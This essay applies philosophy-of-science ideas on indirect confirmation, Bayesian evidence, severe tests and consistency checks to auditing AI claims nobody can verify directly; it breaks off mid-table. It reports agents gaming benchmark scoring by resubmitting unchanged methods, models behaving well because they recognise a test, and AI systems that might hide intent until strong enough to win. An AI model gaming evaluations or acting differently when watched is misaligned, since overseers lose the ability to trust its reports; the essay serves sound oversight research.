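# Indirect confirmation and consilience as ways to check AI claims that nobody can verify directly

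## Claims that cannot be checked directly

Indirect confirmation is the support a claim gains when its implications turn out to be true, in cases where nobody can check the claim itself. Scientists have relied on it for claims about atoms, distant causes and the deep past. A related idea, consilience, is when a hypothesis formed to explain one class of facts also accounts, without adjustment, for facts of a different kind. Both ideas come from the philosophy of science, and they now matter to people who use AI systems because those systems increasingly make claims that no human can check directly.

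A person or group less able than the AI, called the auditor, must still decide whether to accept such a claim. The auditor would prefer a direct check, which establishes the claim itself by observing the fact it states or verifying a complete proof.

Four obstacles commonly prevent a direct check. The outcome may be too far ahead, as with a forecast for 2090 that someone has to act on now. The subject may be unobservable, as another person's thoughts are. The reasoning may be too long for anyone to have time to read, or may use ideas that no living expert has met. And whoever holds the evidence may withhold it, as a company does when it announces what its AI system found but doesn't release the data. Time, a better microscope or a court order can remove some of these obstacles, so whether a claim can be checked directly depends on who is checking it and when.

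### When a computer can check the proof

In mathematics, an auditor can sometimes get a direct check of a claim that is far beyond her understanding. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. The proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reported that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the argument from end to end. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a prose version at about 60,000 pages. Mathematicians checked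 the proof in a day, although they usually need months to check a major proof, as *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out.

They could do it because the code is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel compares every step with a fixed list of rules. If the kernel accepts them all, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of whether the author is skilled, honest or human. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work to write. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's AI agents wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

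*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the audit of the Riemann proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some that outside contributors had written in different programming languages. For two of these checkers there is also a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that no false proof can get past them.

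In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that mathematicians want proofs they can understand and share, and that this one gives them no insight. This is a fair complaint about the proof's usefulness, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. They also explain that a proof is such good evidence because, in principle, a person can check it without trusting anybody.

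The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zeros solve the equation. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the main result of the paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A direct check also takes equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the work until the company lent him a machine large enough to compile it.

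One of Buzzard's cases concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom Math has an AI-written formal proof of it. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, also written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have read the hardest of them carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof goes through. A wrong definition would probably have made the statement false, and a false statement has no valid proof. The formal proof directly verifies the statement as written, and so also gives indirect evidence that the definitions are right.

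Outside mathematics, a certificate covers less. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which an AI system has produced a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, the large trial in patients that comes before approval. No human understands how the system found the treatment. The doctors who ran such a trial would have seen what happened to their patients during the trial, but they would have no direct way to check whether the treatment does harm after thirty years.

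### Accessible information

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that separates what people can reliably learn from an AI system from what they may be unable to get out of it. Information is accessible if a person can check it directly, given other accessible information. It is also accessible by transfer. If training has produced a system that answers some checkable question well, and the simplest system that can do this would also answer a further question, then that further answer is accessible. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under both rules. To build this set, one starts with what people can check, adds what transfer supplies, uses all of it to check more, and repeats until nothing new is added. All other information is inaccessible.

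Christiano's example of transfer is a system that is trained to predict the next minute, hour or day and may then be able to predict the next month or year. If the system had in effect learned a perfect simulation of the physics, one could run it for longer. He doubted that this sort of transfer would work and did not know whether long-range predictions could be obtained at all. But transfer is the only way to get such predictions, since nobody can check them in time.

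He illustrated the boundary with pairs of questions. People can check what Alice will say but not what she is thinking, whether a machine will break tomorrow but not whether one of its components has damage that is hard to observe, and whether an argument is convincing but not whether it is correct. The two questions in a pair are often closely connected. Alice's thoughts cause her words, so a system that predicts her words well may contain a detailed representation of her thoughts. But it may not describe those thoughts when asked, because describing them takes additional machinery that the training for good predictions did not reward.

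Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) illustrates the problem with a world that has machine learning but never had Newton. People there train a system on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions many days ahead. They can check every prediction by observing the planets. But when they ask the system to explain plainly why the planets move as they do, they can't tell whether the explanation is right, because nobody knows the law of gravity. They can reward accurate predictions and explanations that are short and sound plausible, which is why Christiano worried that training would produce answers fitted to what the checker would accept.

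### The comparison with science

Real astronomers were once in much the same position as Flint's imaginary people, and they got out of it. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has suggested applying the way they did so to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Scalable oversight aims to get true answers from a system even when no human knows or can verify them. Hubinger argues that science has long done something similar, because societies converged on truths that none of their members had known beforehand, without any known answers to check against.

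Hubinger names several things that made this possible. People can see which ideas predict the results of experiments or solve practical problems. Peer review rewards work that colleagues approve of, though Hubinger is sceptical of it because in some disciplines it has taught researchers to massage their data until something interesting appears. He gives more credit to people who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find, including failures. Markets let people profit from a good idea before the outcome has shown that it was good. Experiments and practical results are the most important check on the others, because investors are betting on outcomes that will arrive later, and reviewers who never see an outcome can agree with one another and be wrong.

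Christiano also treated scientific theories as the standard case. People infer that electrons exist from the behaviour of things large enough to see, and sometimes the only reason to believe a theory is that it has predicted well so far. This worried him little in science, where hypotheses are usually very simple. He was more concerned about judgments like an experienced programmer's hunch that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. The hunch may have a good record, but the programmer can say little to justify it, and what an AI system has learned may be more like the hunch than the theory.

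The main difference between checking a scientific theory and checking an AI system's claim is that the AI may influence the evidence. It may propose the tests, run them and write up the results, and its training may have rewarded it for being convincing. Researchers can fool themselves or their colleagues, and some have published invented data for years, but the natural phenomena they study do not select evidence to persuade anyone. An auditor of an AI's claim therefore has to ask how the evidence was produced and selected, as well as whether it supports the claim. If she is less able than the AI, she may have only another AI to turn to, whereas scientists who suspect a colleague can consult other people of equal skill.

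### How far evidence should move an auditor

In an invented case, an AI system says that a new alloy will not crack in 40 years of service, and the auditor, an engineer, has to decide this year whether to build with it. A direct check would take 40 years. A formal proof could not replace it, because the proof would have to start from equations that may not describe the real metal accurately. The claim has test consequences, which are things that the auditor can check and that should hold if the claim is true. Before she checks any of them, she gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, perhaps because about one in five such claims has held up in her experience.

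Written as odds, 20% is 1 to 4: one chance that the claim is true against four that it is false. (To get back to a percentage, divide the first number by the sum of the two.) Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells her how to change the odds when evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

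Counting shows why the rule works. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims like this one are true and 80 are false, and that an alloy passes a test 90% of the time if the claim about it is true and 30% of the time if the claim is false. Then the alloy passes for 18 of the true claims and 24 of the false ones. An auditor who knows only that her alloy passed should put the odds that the claim is true at 18 to 24, or 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%. The rule gives the same answer in one step, since 90 divided by 30 is 3, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4. If her alloy had failed, the odds would have been 2 to 56, and her confidence would have dropped to about 3%.

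So the alloy can pass a test that good alloys nearly always pass, and the claim can still be more likely false than true. The odds rose because good alloys pass 90% of the time and bad ones only 30%. If bad alloys also passed 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the auditor would have learned nothing. To raise her confidence from 20% to 90%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36, and to reach 99% she needs 396.

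The starting figure is a judgement, and another engineer might say 2%. After a likelihood ratio of 3, the two still disagree widely, at 43% and 6%. After a ratio of 1,000, they are at 99.6% and 95%, a difference too small to matter for most purposes. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) describes science as a process that lets people who will never agree on their starting odds at least agree on where the giant likelihood ratios are. The process is slow because it deliberately leaves out much of the weaker evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and Cotra reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. An engineer who must decide this year will often have to act on smaller ratios than a scientist would accept.

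She will also have to estimate both halves of the ratio, and the half for false claims is usually harder. She can often work out from the claim itself what a sound alloy should do in a test. How often an unsound alloy would do the same depends on everything else that could lead to a pass, including the possibility that the AI system proposed that test because it predicted the alloy would pass.

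## What a successful prediction says about a claim

When the engineer works out how a sound alloy should behave in a test and then runs the test, she is using hypothetico-deductive confirmation. A hypothesis gains support when something she has deduced from it turns out to be true. Sprenger (2011), in *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation*, gives the standard definition. Evidence e confirms a hypothesis h, relative to auxiliary assumptions k, if:

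- h and k do not contradict each other;
- h and k together entail e, so that e must be true if they are;
- k alone does not entail e.

Auxiliary assumptions are the other premises needed to get from the hypothesis to the observation. Sprenger illustrates them with Thomas Young's experiment with light. The hypothesis is that light behaves like a wave. The assumptions are that a beam passes through two slits in a plate, that a screen behind the plate records it, and that waves sent through two slits interfere with each other. Together, the hypothesis and assumptions entail that light and dark bands will appear on the screen, and the bands do appear.

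For the alloy, h is the claim that it will not crack in 40 years. Suppose a machine can bend a sample several million times in six weeks, and k is the assumption that this strains the metal as much as 40 years of traffic would. Then h and k together entail that the sample will not crack. The third condition excludes worthless tests. If the machine were too weak to crack any metal, k alone would entail that the sample will not crack, so the result would not confirm h.

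### How much a pass is worth

The definition covers whether evidence supports a claim but not how much, which we can calculate with Bayes's rule. If h and k entail e, then e is certain when the claim is true (taking k for granted), so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability of e when the claim is false. How strongly a successful prediction supports the claim therefore depends only on how likely the prediction would be to succeed if the claim were false.

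The engineer starts at 20% confidence, or odds of 1 to 4. If unsound alloys pass the machine's test half the time, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and her confidence rises to 33%. If only one unsound alloy in twenty passes, the ratio is 20, the odds become 20 to 4, and her confidence rises to 83%. In practice, the prediction seldom follows strictly from the claim, because a sound sample may crack from a scratch. But if sound alloys pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 5%, her confidence still rises to 82%.

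In *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* (1992), Earman and Salmon put the same result another way:

new probability of h = old probability of h ÷ probability of e before the test

With the lenient machine, the engineer expects a pass with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a pass raises her confidence in the claim to 0.2 / 0.6 = 33%. With the strict machine, she expects a pass with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, so a pass raises her confidence to 0.2 / 0.24 = 83%. The less she expected the pass, the more it raises her confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Confirmation* (2013) lists this as the surprising prediction theorem.

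### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper judged a hypothesis by how well it had survived severe tests, not by how probable the evidence made it. He wanted the evidence to come from a sincere and ingenious attempt to prove the hypothesis false. In *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that he never managed to say what severity was. On her account, data that fit a claim are evidence for it only if the procedure that produced them would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. She calls it "bad evidence, no test" when nothing in the procedure could have exposed the error.

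Popper, Mayo and a follower of Bayes would all prefer the strict machine to the lenient one. But on Mayo's account, we should assess the whole procedure as well as the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that would make other models less deceptive, less sycophantic and so on, and scored each method on benchmarks. They monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher mark through random variation in the scoring. A poor method is more likely to get a high mark in five attempts than in one, and the mark alone doesn't show how many attempts there were. A Bayesian can allow for this too, if she knows about the other attempts and includes them in the evidence.

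Both approaches depend on the probability of a pass if the claim is false, which is the harder half of the likelihood ratio to estimate. The engineer can run the machine on fifty alloys that are known to have cracked in service and count how many survive. If an AI system proposes a new theory of what causes an illness, there is no comparable set of false theories to count. Mayo points out that if the theory is false, the alternatives include every theory that nobody has thought of yet. Her own method faces a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that error rates are easiest to calculate in controlled experiments, such as blinded medical trials, and that it is much less clear how to calculate them for broad theories. An auditor of such a theory can work out what each rival explanation she knows of predicts, but she cannot do this for rivals she doesn't know of.

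### Irrelevant additions

Suppose the AI's report concludes that the alloy will not crack in 40 years and that inspections can stop. Inspectors also look for rusted bolts and collision damage, and bending metal samples in a machine gives no information about either. Yet if "the alloy will not crack", together with k, entails that the sample survives, then so does "the alloy will not crack and inspections can stop", because adding a premise to a valid deduction never makes it invalid. All the conditions in the definition hold, so under the definition the surviving sample confirms the whole conclusion. The same is true of any other addition that does not contradict the rest. In Sprenger's example, Young's bands of light confirm the claim that light is an electromagnetic wave and the Earth is a disc.

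This is the problem of irrelevant conjunction, also called the tacking paradox. It gets worse if we accept the natural-sounding principle that evidence for a claim is evidence for everything the claim entails. The sample supports "no cracks, and inspections can stop", which entails "inspections can stop", so the sample would support that too. By the same steps, evidence for any claim would also be evidence for almost every other claim.

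The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed living with the problem by localising the confirmation. "Inspections can stop" does not entail, even with the help of k, that the sample survives. The sample therefore gives it no support of its own, and only the claim about cracking earns any credit. Bayesians reach a similar position with numbers. Suppose the engineer thinks it 50% likely that inspections can stop, and treats this as unrelated to whether the alloy cracks. The strict test then has these effects:

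| Claim | Before the test | After the test | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alloy will not crack | 20% | 83% | 20 |
| Inspections can stop | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Both | 10% | 42% | 6.4 |

Mayo does not accept this solution, because the evidence still counts in favour of the combined claim although nobody has tried to find out whether inspections are needed. When a reader of her post objected that the test had at least ruled out one way for the combined claim to be false, she replied that such a procedure invites errors. The reader's arithmetic is right, since the combined claim is four times as probable as before. But an engineer who heard only that the evidence had quadrupled the probability of the report's conclusion could easily stop the inspections, so the engineer needs the figure for each part.

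Ken Gemes tried to repair the definition itself to block a related trick, which is to weaken the prediction by adding an alternative. If the claim entails "the sample survives", it also entails "the sample survives or the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres high", which anyone can verify by measuring the tower. Gemes required e to be a content part of what h and k jointly assert. Roughly, every way of making the prediction true must be compatible with the claim it came from. "Sample A survived" is a content part of "samples A and B survived", because A's survival is compatible with B's. "Sample A survived or sample B survived" is not a content part of "sample A survived", because it would also be true if only B had survived.

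This rule stops padded predictions but not padded claims, as Sprenger shows in *A Synthesis of Hempelian and Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* (2013). "The sample survived" is a content part of "the sample survived and inspections can stop", so the rule lets the sample's survival confirm the whole claim. Gemes therefore added a requirement to divide a theory into its natural axioms and credit only those that the deduction uses. Sprenger objects that it is often unclear which axioms are natural, and that the resulting definition is complicated and hard to grasp.

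His own proposal is to confirm a theory part by part. The parts must add up to the whole theory, and each must have been tested by some evidence that could have counted against it. His example is Kepler's three laws of planetary motion. Observations of one planet at different times can test the first two laws, which describe the shape of its orbit and its changing speed. The third law relates the size of an orbit to the time a planet takes to complete it, so testing it requires at least two planets, and an astronomer who had tracked only Mars would not have confirmed the whole theory.

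An auditor can use Sprenger's rule without the formal logic by asking which result would have counted against each part of a report. No result from the bending machine could have counted against stopping inspections. The rule is easy to apply here because the report joins its two claims with "and", which shows where to separate them. If the report had concluded that "the alloy is maintenance-free", the engineer would have had to notice that this was more than a claim about cracking.

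### Assumptions that can make anything fit

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that most of the important hypotheses in physics concern things nobody can see, so they entail nothing observable without auxiliary assumptions. But the definition puts almost no limit on what those assumptions may be. Suppose h and e are any two claims that could be true together and could also be false together, and let k be "if h then e". Then h and k together entail e, but k alone does not, since k would also be true if h and e were both false. So e confirms h relative to k, whatever h and e are about.

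An AI could use this move in a report without it looking odd. It might state that alloys of this family that resist cracking for 40 years turn blue in acid, and that the sample turned blue in acid. This would satisfy the definition, but if the engineer cannot judge the statement about acid, she has only replaced one claim she must accept on the AI's word with another.

Clark Glymour used a version of this argument to call hypothetico-deductivism hopeless. He argued that once somebody has observed e, "if h then e" follows and can be added to the background knowledge, so any true observation confirms any hypothesis. Sprenger replies that this counts the evidence twice, first to establish the assumption "if h then e" and then to confirm the hypothesis using that assumption. The assumption needs independent support, and researchers can test it separately.

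The engineer could do this by collecting fifty old alloys with known histories and putting them in acid. If every alloy that lasted 40 years turns blue, the assumption has support of its own, but the blue sample may still not be evidence for the claim, because the alloys that cracked may turn blue too. "If h then e" describes only what happens when the claim is true. The likelihood ratio also depends on what happens when it is false, so she must see how the cracked alloys react as well. Her experiment also rests on new assumptions, such as that the records of the old alloys are accurate. She can stop when she reaches assumptions that she can check herself or has reason to trust apart from the AI's word, which she has not yet done if the AI also supplied the records.

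Scientists have had to judge adjustable assumptions before, in the long dispute over the nature of light. Supporters of the wave theory deduced a series of observed effects from it, including diffraction, the spreading of light around edges. Supporters of the particle theory kept their hypothesis and changed their other assumptions until the same effects followed. By the bare definition of confirmation, the effects confirmed both theories equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the particle theorists did not claim equal confirmation, and it was quite clear that they were fixing weaknesses in their theory while the wave theorists were having successes. Duhem concluded that logic "is not the only rule for our judgments".

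### What a failed test refutes

Duhem's point also applies to failed tests. If h and k together entail that the sample survives, and it cracks, then at least one of them is false. The alloy may be unsound, or the machine may strain metal more than traffic does, and the crack alone does not show which.

How much the engineer should blame the alloy or the machine for a crack depends on what she believed before the test. Suppose she is 90% sure that the machine works. A working machine cracks 95% of unsound samples and no sound ones, and a faulty one cracks half of all samples, sound or not. If she had given the alloy a 20% chance of being sound, a crack lowers that to about 1% and slightly raises her confidence in the machine, to 93%. If she had given the alloy a 90% chance, a crack lowers that to 33% and her confidence in the machine to 63%. She would then have good reason to examine the machine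 before rejecting the alloy.

So an AI system can answer any failed test by blaming an assumption, such as that the sample had no flaws or that the laboratory was cool enough. Such answers are sometimes right. Nineteenth-century astronomers twice blamed an unseen planet when a known one departed from its predicted path. They found the first, Neptune, but never found the second, Vulcan. The engineer can limit the excuses by testing the assumptions before she tests the claim. If the machine first sorts several alloys of known quality correctly, blaming it later is much harder. If the AI blames the temperature, she can repeat the test at the right temperature.

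### Measuring something else

A wrong assumption is most dangerous when the test succeeds, because nobody then has a reason to look for it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that we should be especially optimistic about automating alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend) when people can evaluate the results by experiment or by formal methods. One reply to the essay was that experimenters often do not measure what they think they are measuring.

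The reply's example concerned neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources give the time cells take to reabsorb them as about 1 millisecond, and others give about 10. According to the critic, the researchers behind the lower figure measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells and assumed that it left mainly by reabsorption, when most of it drifted away. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the mistake, because it would give 1 millisecond every time.

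Carlsmith answered that experiments can test this explanation once somebody has suggested it. That is fair, but somebody has to suggest it first. The critic added that when an AI system names something missing from an analysis, people can usually check whether it is right, but they cannot check a reply that nothing is missing.

Wentworth (2022), in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, describes a company that tested different versions of its sign-up pages to learn what its users cared about. He later found that some of the largest effects had come from server delays. Changing the order of two screens had helped because it hid a delay, and the content of the screens mattered little. He advises measuring many things at once. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman's story of a researcher who wanted to know how rats recognised a particular door in a corridor. The researcher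 repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats still found the door. They were relying on the sound of the floor, and stopped finding the door only when he laid the corridor in sand.

Wentworth believes, from his own experience and not from a count, that the large majority of experiments go wrong in this way. That may well be too pessimistic for fields with well-understood instruments. He grants that people sometimes know exactly what they are measuring, but says they can then usually predict the result and so learn little from it. A reader cautioned that the remedy has a risk, because the more things one measures, the more of them will be correlated by chance.

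Research on AI safety depends heavily on assumptions of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and must judge what the results imply about the system's behaviour elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in such judgments. In one of their examples, an AI agent writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name and behave well because of it. If so, the assumption that it behaves in the test as it would elsewhere is false, and a reviewer who reads only the score cannot tell.

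The experiments by Chen and colleagues show how to test such an assumption. Their agents improved each model's scores on three to five benchmarks for a given failure, such as deception. If a method makes a model less deceptive, we can expect higher scores only if the benchmarks measure deception. So the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents and also tested the models in simulated conversations of several turns, designed to bring out bad behaviour. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods did better in almost all of the conversations. When the agents had worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so higher scores on that benchmark would have been a poor guide to whether the model had become less deceptive. The hidden benchmark and the conversations are also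 proxies, so they leave some doubt about how the models would behave in real use.

### Consequences that nobody can check

An auditor often cares less about a theory than about one of its consequences that she cannot check. Evidence for the theory need not be evidence for that consequence. Under the hypothetico-deductive definition, observing a million white swans confirms that all swans are white but not that the next swan will be white, because the claim about the next swan entails nothing about the million already observed.

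Under Bayes's rule, support can extend to the next swan, but it doesn't have to. Earman and Salmon give an example with ten chess players who are equally likely to win a tournament. Two women and one man are local juniors, two men are local seniors, two men are juniors from out of town, and three women are seniors from out of town. Learning that a woman won raises the probability that the winner is from out of town from 5 in 10 to 3 in 5. "The winner is from out of town or a senior" follows from "the winner is from out of town", yet its probability falls from 7 in 10 to 3 in 5. It is false only if a local junior won, which is now more likely because two of the three local juniors are women.

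The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less artificial example. A company's revenue grew last year, which supports the hypothesis that revenue grew at every company in its sector. But the same growth may be evidence against revenue growth at a particular competitor, because the company may have grown by taking that competitor's customers.

The same thing can happen with an AI report. Suppose now that the AI makes a bolder claim about an alloy, that it resists cracking under any load at any age, and that the engineer wants to know only whether it will last 40 years in her bridge. To save time, the machine uses much heavier loads than the bridge will ever carry. She thinks that 100 alloys like this one would divide as follows:

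| Kind of alloy | Number | Survives the machine | Lasts in the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists cracking under any load at any age | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong when new, brittle with age | 30 | Yes | No |
| Cracks only under very heavy loads | 40 | No | Yes |
| Cracks easily | 10 | No | No |

The sample survives, which leaves 50 of the 100 alloys. The AI's claim is true of 20 of them, so its probability has doubled from 20% to 40%. But 60 of the original 100 alloys would have lasted in the bridge, and only 20 of the remaining 50 would, so the probability that the bridge is safe has fallen from 60% to 40%. It would be accurate to report that the test strongly confirmed the AI's claim, even though the engineer should now be more worried about the bridge than she was before.

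A consequence of a theory is true whenever the theory is true, so it is at least as probable as the theory, even though evidence that makes the theory more probable may not make the consequence more probable. If the engineer can raise the theory's probability to 95%, she can be at least 95% confident that the bridge will last. More runs of the same machine will not raise it that far, because alloys that turn brittle with age survive every run. She needs a test that those alloys fail, such as bending a sample she has aged with heat, if she has good grounds to think that heat ages the metal as time does.

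Localised confirmation does not help with this problem and in one way makes it worse. "The alloy will hold for ten years and for the thirty years after that" has the same logical form as "the alloy will not crack and inspections can stop". In each case the evidence bears on one part, and a rule that supports only the part used in the deduction gives no support to the other. Yet an engineer may learn something about the next thirty years from the first ten, because the same metal is under the same strain. She learns little from them about rusted bolts, which also affect whether inspections can stop. She needs to know something about metals as well as logic to use this difference.

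Even then, some rival hypotheses will agree with the AI's claim on everything she can test. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented predicates to show this. In a version about ravens, the rival hypothesis is that ravens are black if first examined before a certain future date and white if first examined later. Every black raven seen so far fits that hypothesis as well as it fits "all ravens are black". Similarly, an alloy might pass every available test and still crack in its thirty-first year for a reason that no test reproduces. The test results cannot make that hypothesis less probable relative to the AI's claim, so how much the engineer trusts the bridge in its thirty-first year depends on how plausible she found the hypothesis before the tests, if she thought of it at all.

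## Which consequences of a claim can be checked

An engineer who cannot observe an alloy in its thirty-first year can still test other consequences of the AI's claim about it. Some take years to test, some require a laboratory, and others require only asking the AI another question.

### What each check takes

An AI that can forecast how an epidemic will develop over ten years should also be able to predict roughly how many people will fall ill next month, and anyone can check that prediction by waiting for the count. But next month's count depends mostly on causes that are already present. If the ten-year forecast depends on a mutation predicted for year six, a correct prediction for next month is little evidence for the longer forecast.

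An experiment takes equipment and skill, but it can shorten the wait. The bending machine, for example, simulates 40 years of traffic in six weeks.

A certificate is extra information that lets people check an answer with a short calculation, which is much easier than finding the answer. Few people can see at a glance that 8,633 is not prime, but anyone given the numbers 89 and 97 can confirm it by multiplying them. Cook's *Automation and Validation* (2025) mentions certificates for optimisation problems, equations and prime numbers.

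A certificate for a claim checks it directly, but a certificate for one of the claim's consequences can also support it indirectly. Suppose an AI claims to have a fast method for factoring any large number, based on mathematics that nobody else understands. An auditor can multiply two secret primes of 300 digits each and give the AI the product. If the AI returns the primes, she has very strong evidence that it has a powerful method, because it would almost certainly have failed without one. She still doesn't know that the method works for every number.

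A certificate is also only as useful as the statement it certifies. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drones and found that the formally verified software relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

Checking whether an AI's answers are logically consistent requires only asking more questions and comparing the replies carefully. Cook's simplest example comes from bookkeeping, where what goes into a transaction must equal what comes out. He describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

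Some claims also have consequences in a better understood field, which experts in that field can check. Suppose an AI translates clay tablets in a script that no scholar can read, and the translation mentions a lunar eclipse on a particular date. An astronomer who knows nothing about the script can calculate whether an eclipse happened on that date.

Most claims that matter have some consequences an auditor can test and others that she can't:

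| Claim | What people can test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific: life on Earth began in hot springs | Whether the necessary chemistry works in hot spring water | Whether it happened there |
| Forecasting: the sea at Rotterdam will be 80 cm higher in 2090 | Sea levels over the next few years; whether the AI's forecasts for other dates and ports fit together | How ice sheets behave at temperatures they have not yet reached |
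| Safety: this AI system would not disable its monitoring even if it could get away with it | What it does in simulated opportunities | What it does when the opportunity is real |
| Moral: farming fish for food is wrong | Whether fish behave as if they feel pain; whether the AI judges similar cases alike | Whether the harm to fish outweighs what people gain |

People disagree about how much the untested part of a safety claim should worry us. *The Problem*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay by Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025), argues that nobody should build AI far more capable than humans until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done without destroying humanity. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reviewed the essay, compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. The owners can learn from a baby dragon too weak to hurt anyone, but what they learn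 has to work the first time they apply it to an adult that can burn the city down.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a difference between the test and the real situation is not enough reason to expect failure. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, and anyone who expects trouble has to say what about the new situation would cause it. He agreed that there is an obvious cause if the AI is working against the people who run it, because it may then behave well until it is strong enough to win. Another commenter compared this to a satellite whose test and launch modes run significantly different code, and whose engineers may only ever test the test mode. Simulated opportunities are therefore much better evidence about a system that cannot tell them from real ones.

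### Consistency between answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, worked out how to find errors in answers that nobody can mark. A model f gives the answer f(x) to a question x. The question has a true answer, but the auditor does not know it. What she needs is a rule with two conditions that she can check herself: P, which concerns the questions, and Q, which concerns the answers. Whenever P holds for some questions, Q must hold for their true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all questions,

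P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In one of their examples, a model estimates how likely Argentina is to win the 2026 World Cup, and then how likely it is to survive the group stage. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage (P), so the second probability must be at least as high as the first (Q). If the model answers 50% and then 40%, it breaks this rule, so at least one answer is wrong. The auditor can find this error without knowing anything about Argentina's football team, though she does not learn which answer is wrong.

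Fluri and colleagues first tried this on chess. Anyone can see which program wins a game, but people cannot reliably judge whether a program that plays far better than they do has assessed a single position correctly. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1, a loss for the player to move, to 1, a win. Even a beginner can recognise some pairs of positions that must have the same rating:

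- If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- If White and Black exchange their set-ups, the position is equivalent.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win.
- If the program plays the move it considers best, its rating should hardly change.

The researchers ran the first check on 200,000 positions and each of the others on 400,000. Leela nearly always passed. Ratings differed by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale, in about 180 positions (0.09%) in the first check and in 0.03% or fewer in each of the others. But a few errors were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

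When the researchers let Leela search eight times as much before it answered, failures fell only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. An algorithm that looked for positions on which the ratings would disagree found up to nine times as many of the largest errors as random sampling did. An auditor who tries only random questions may greatly underestimate how often a program fails on the positions that an opponent would choose.

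For forecasting, they put 380 questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The models broke the rules often:

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
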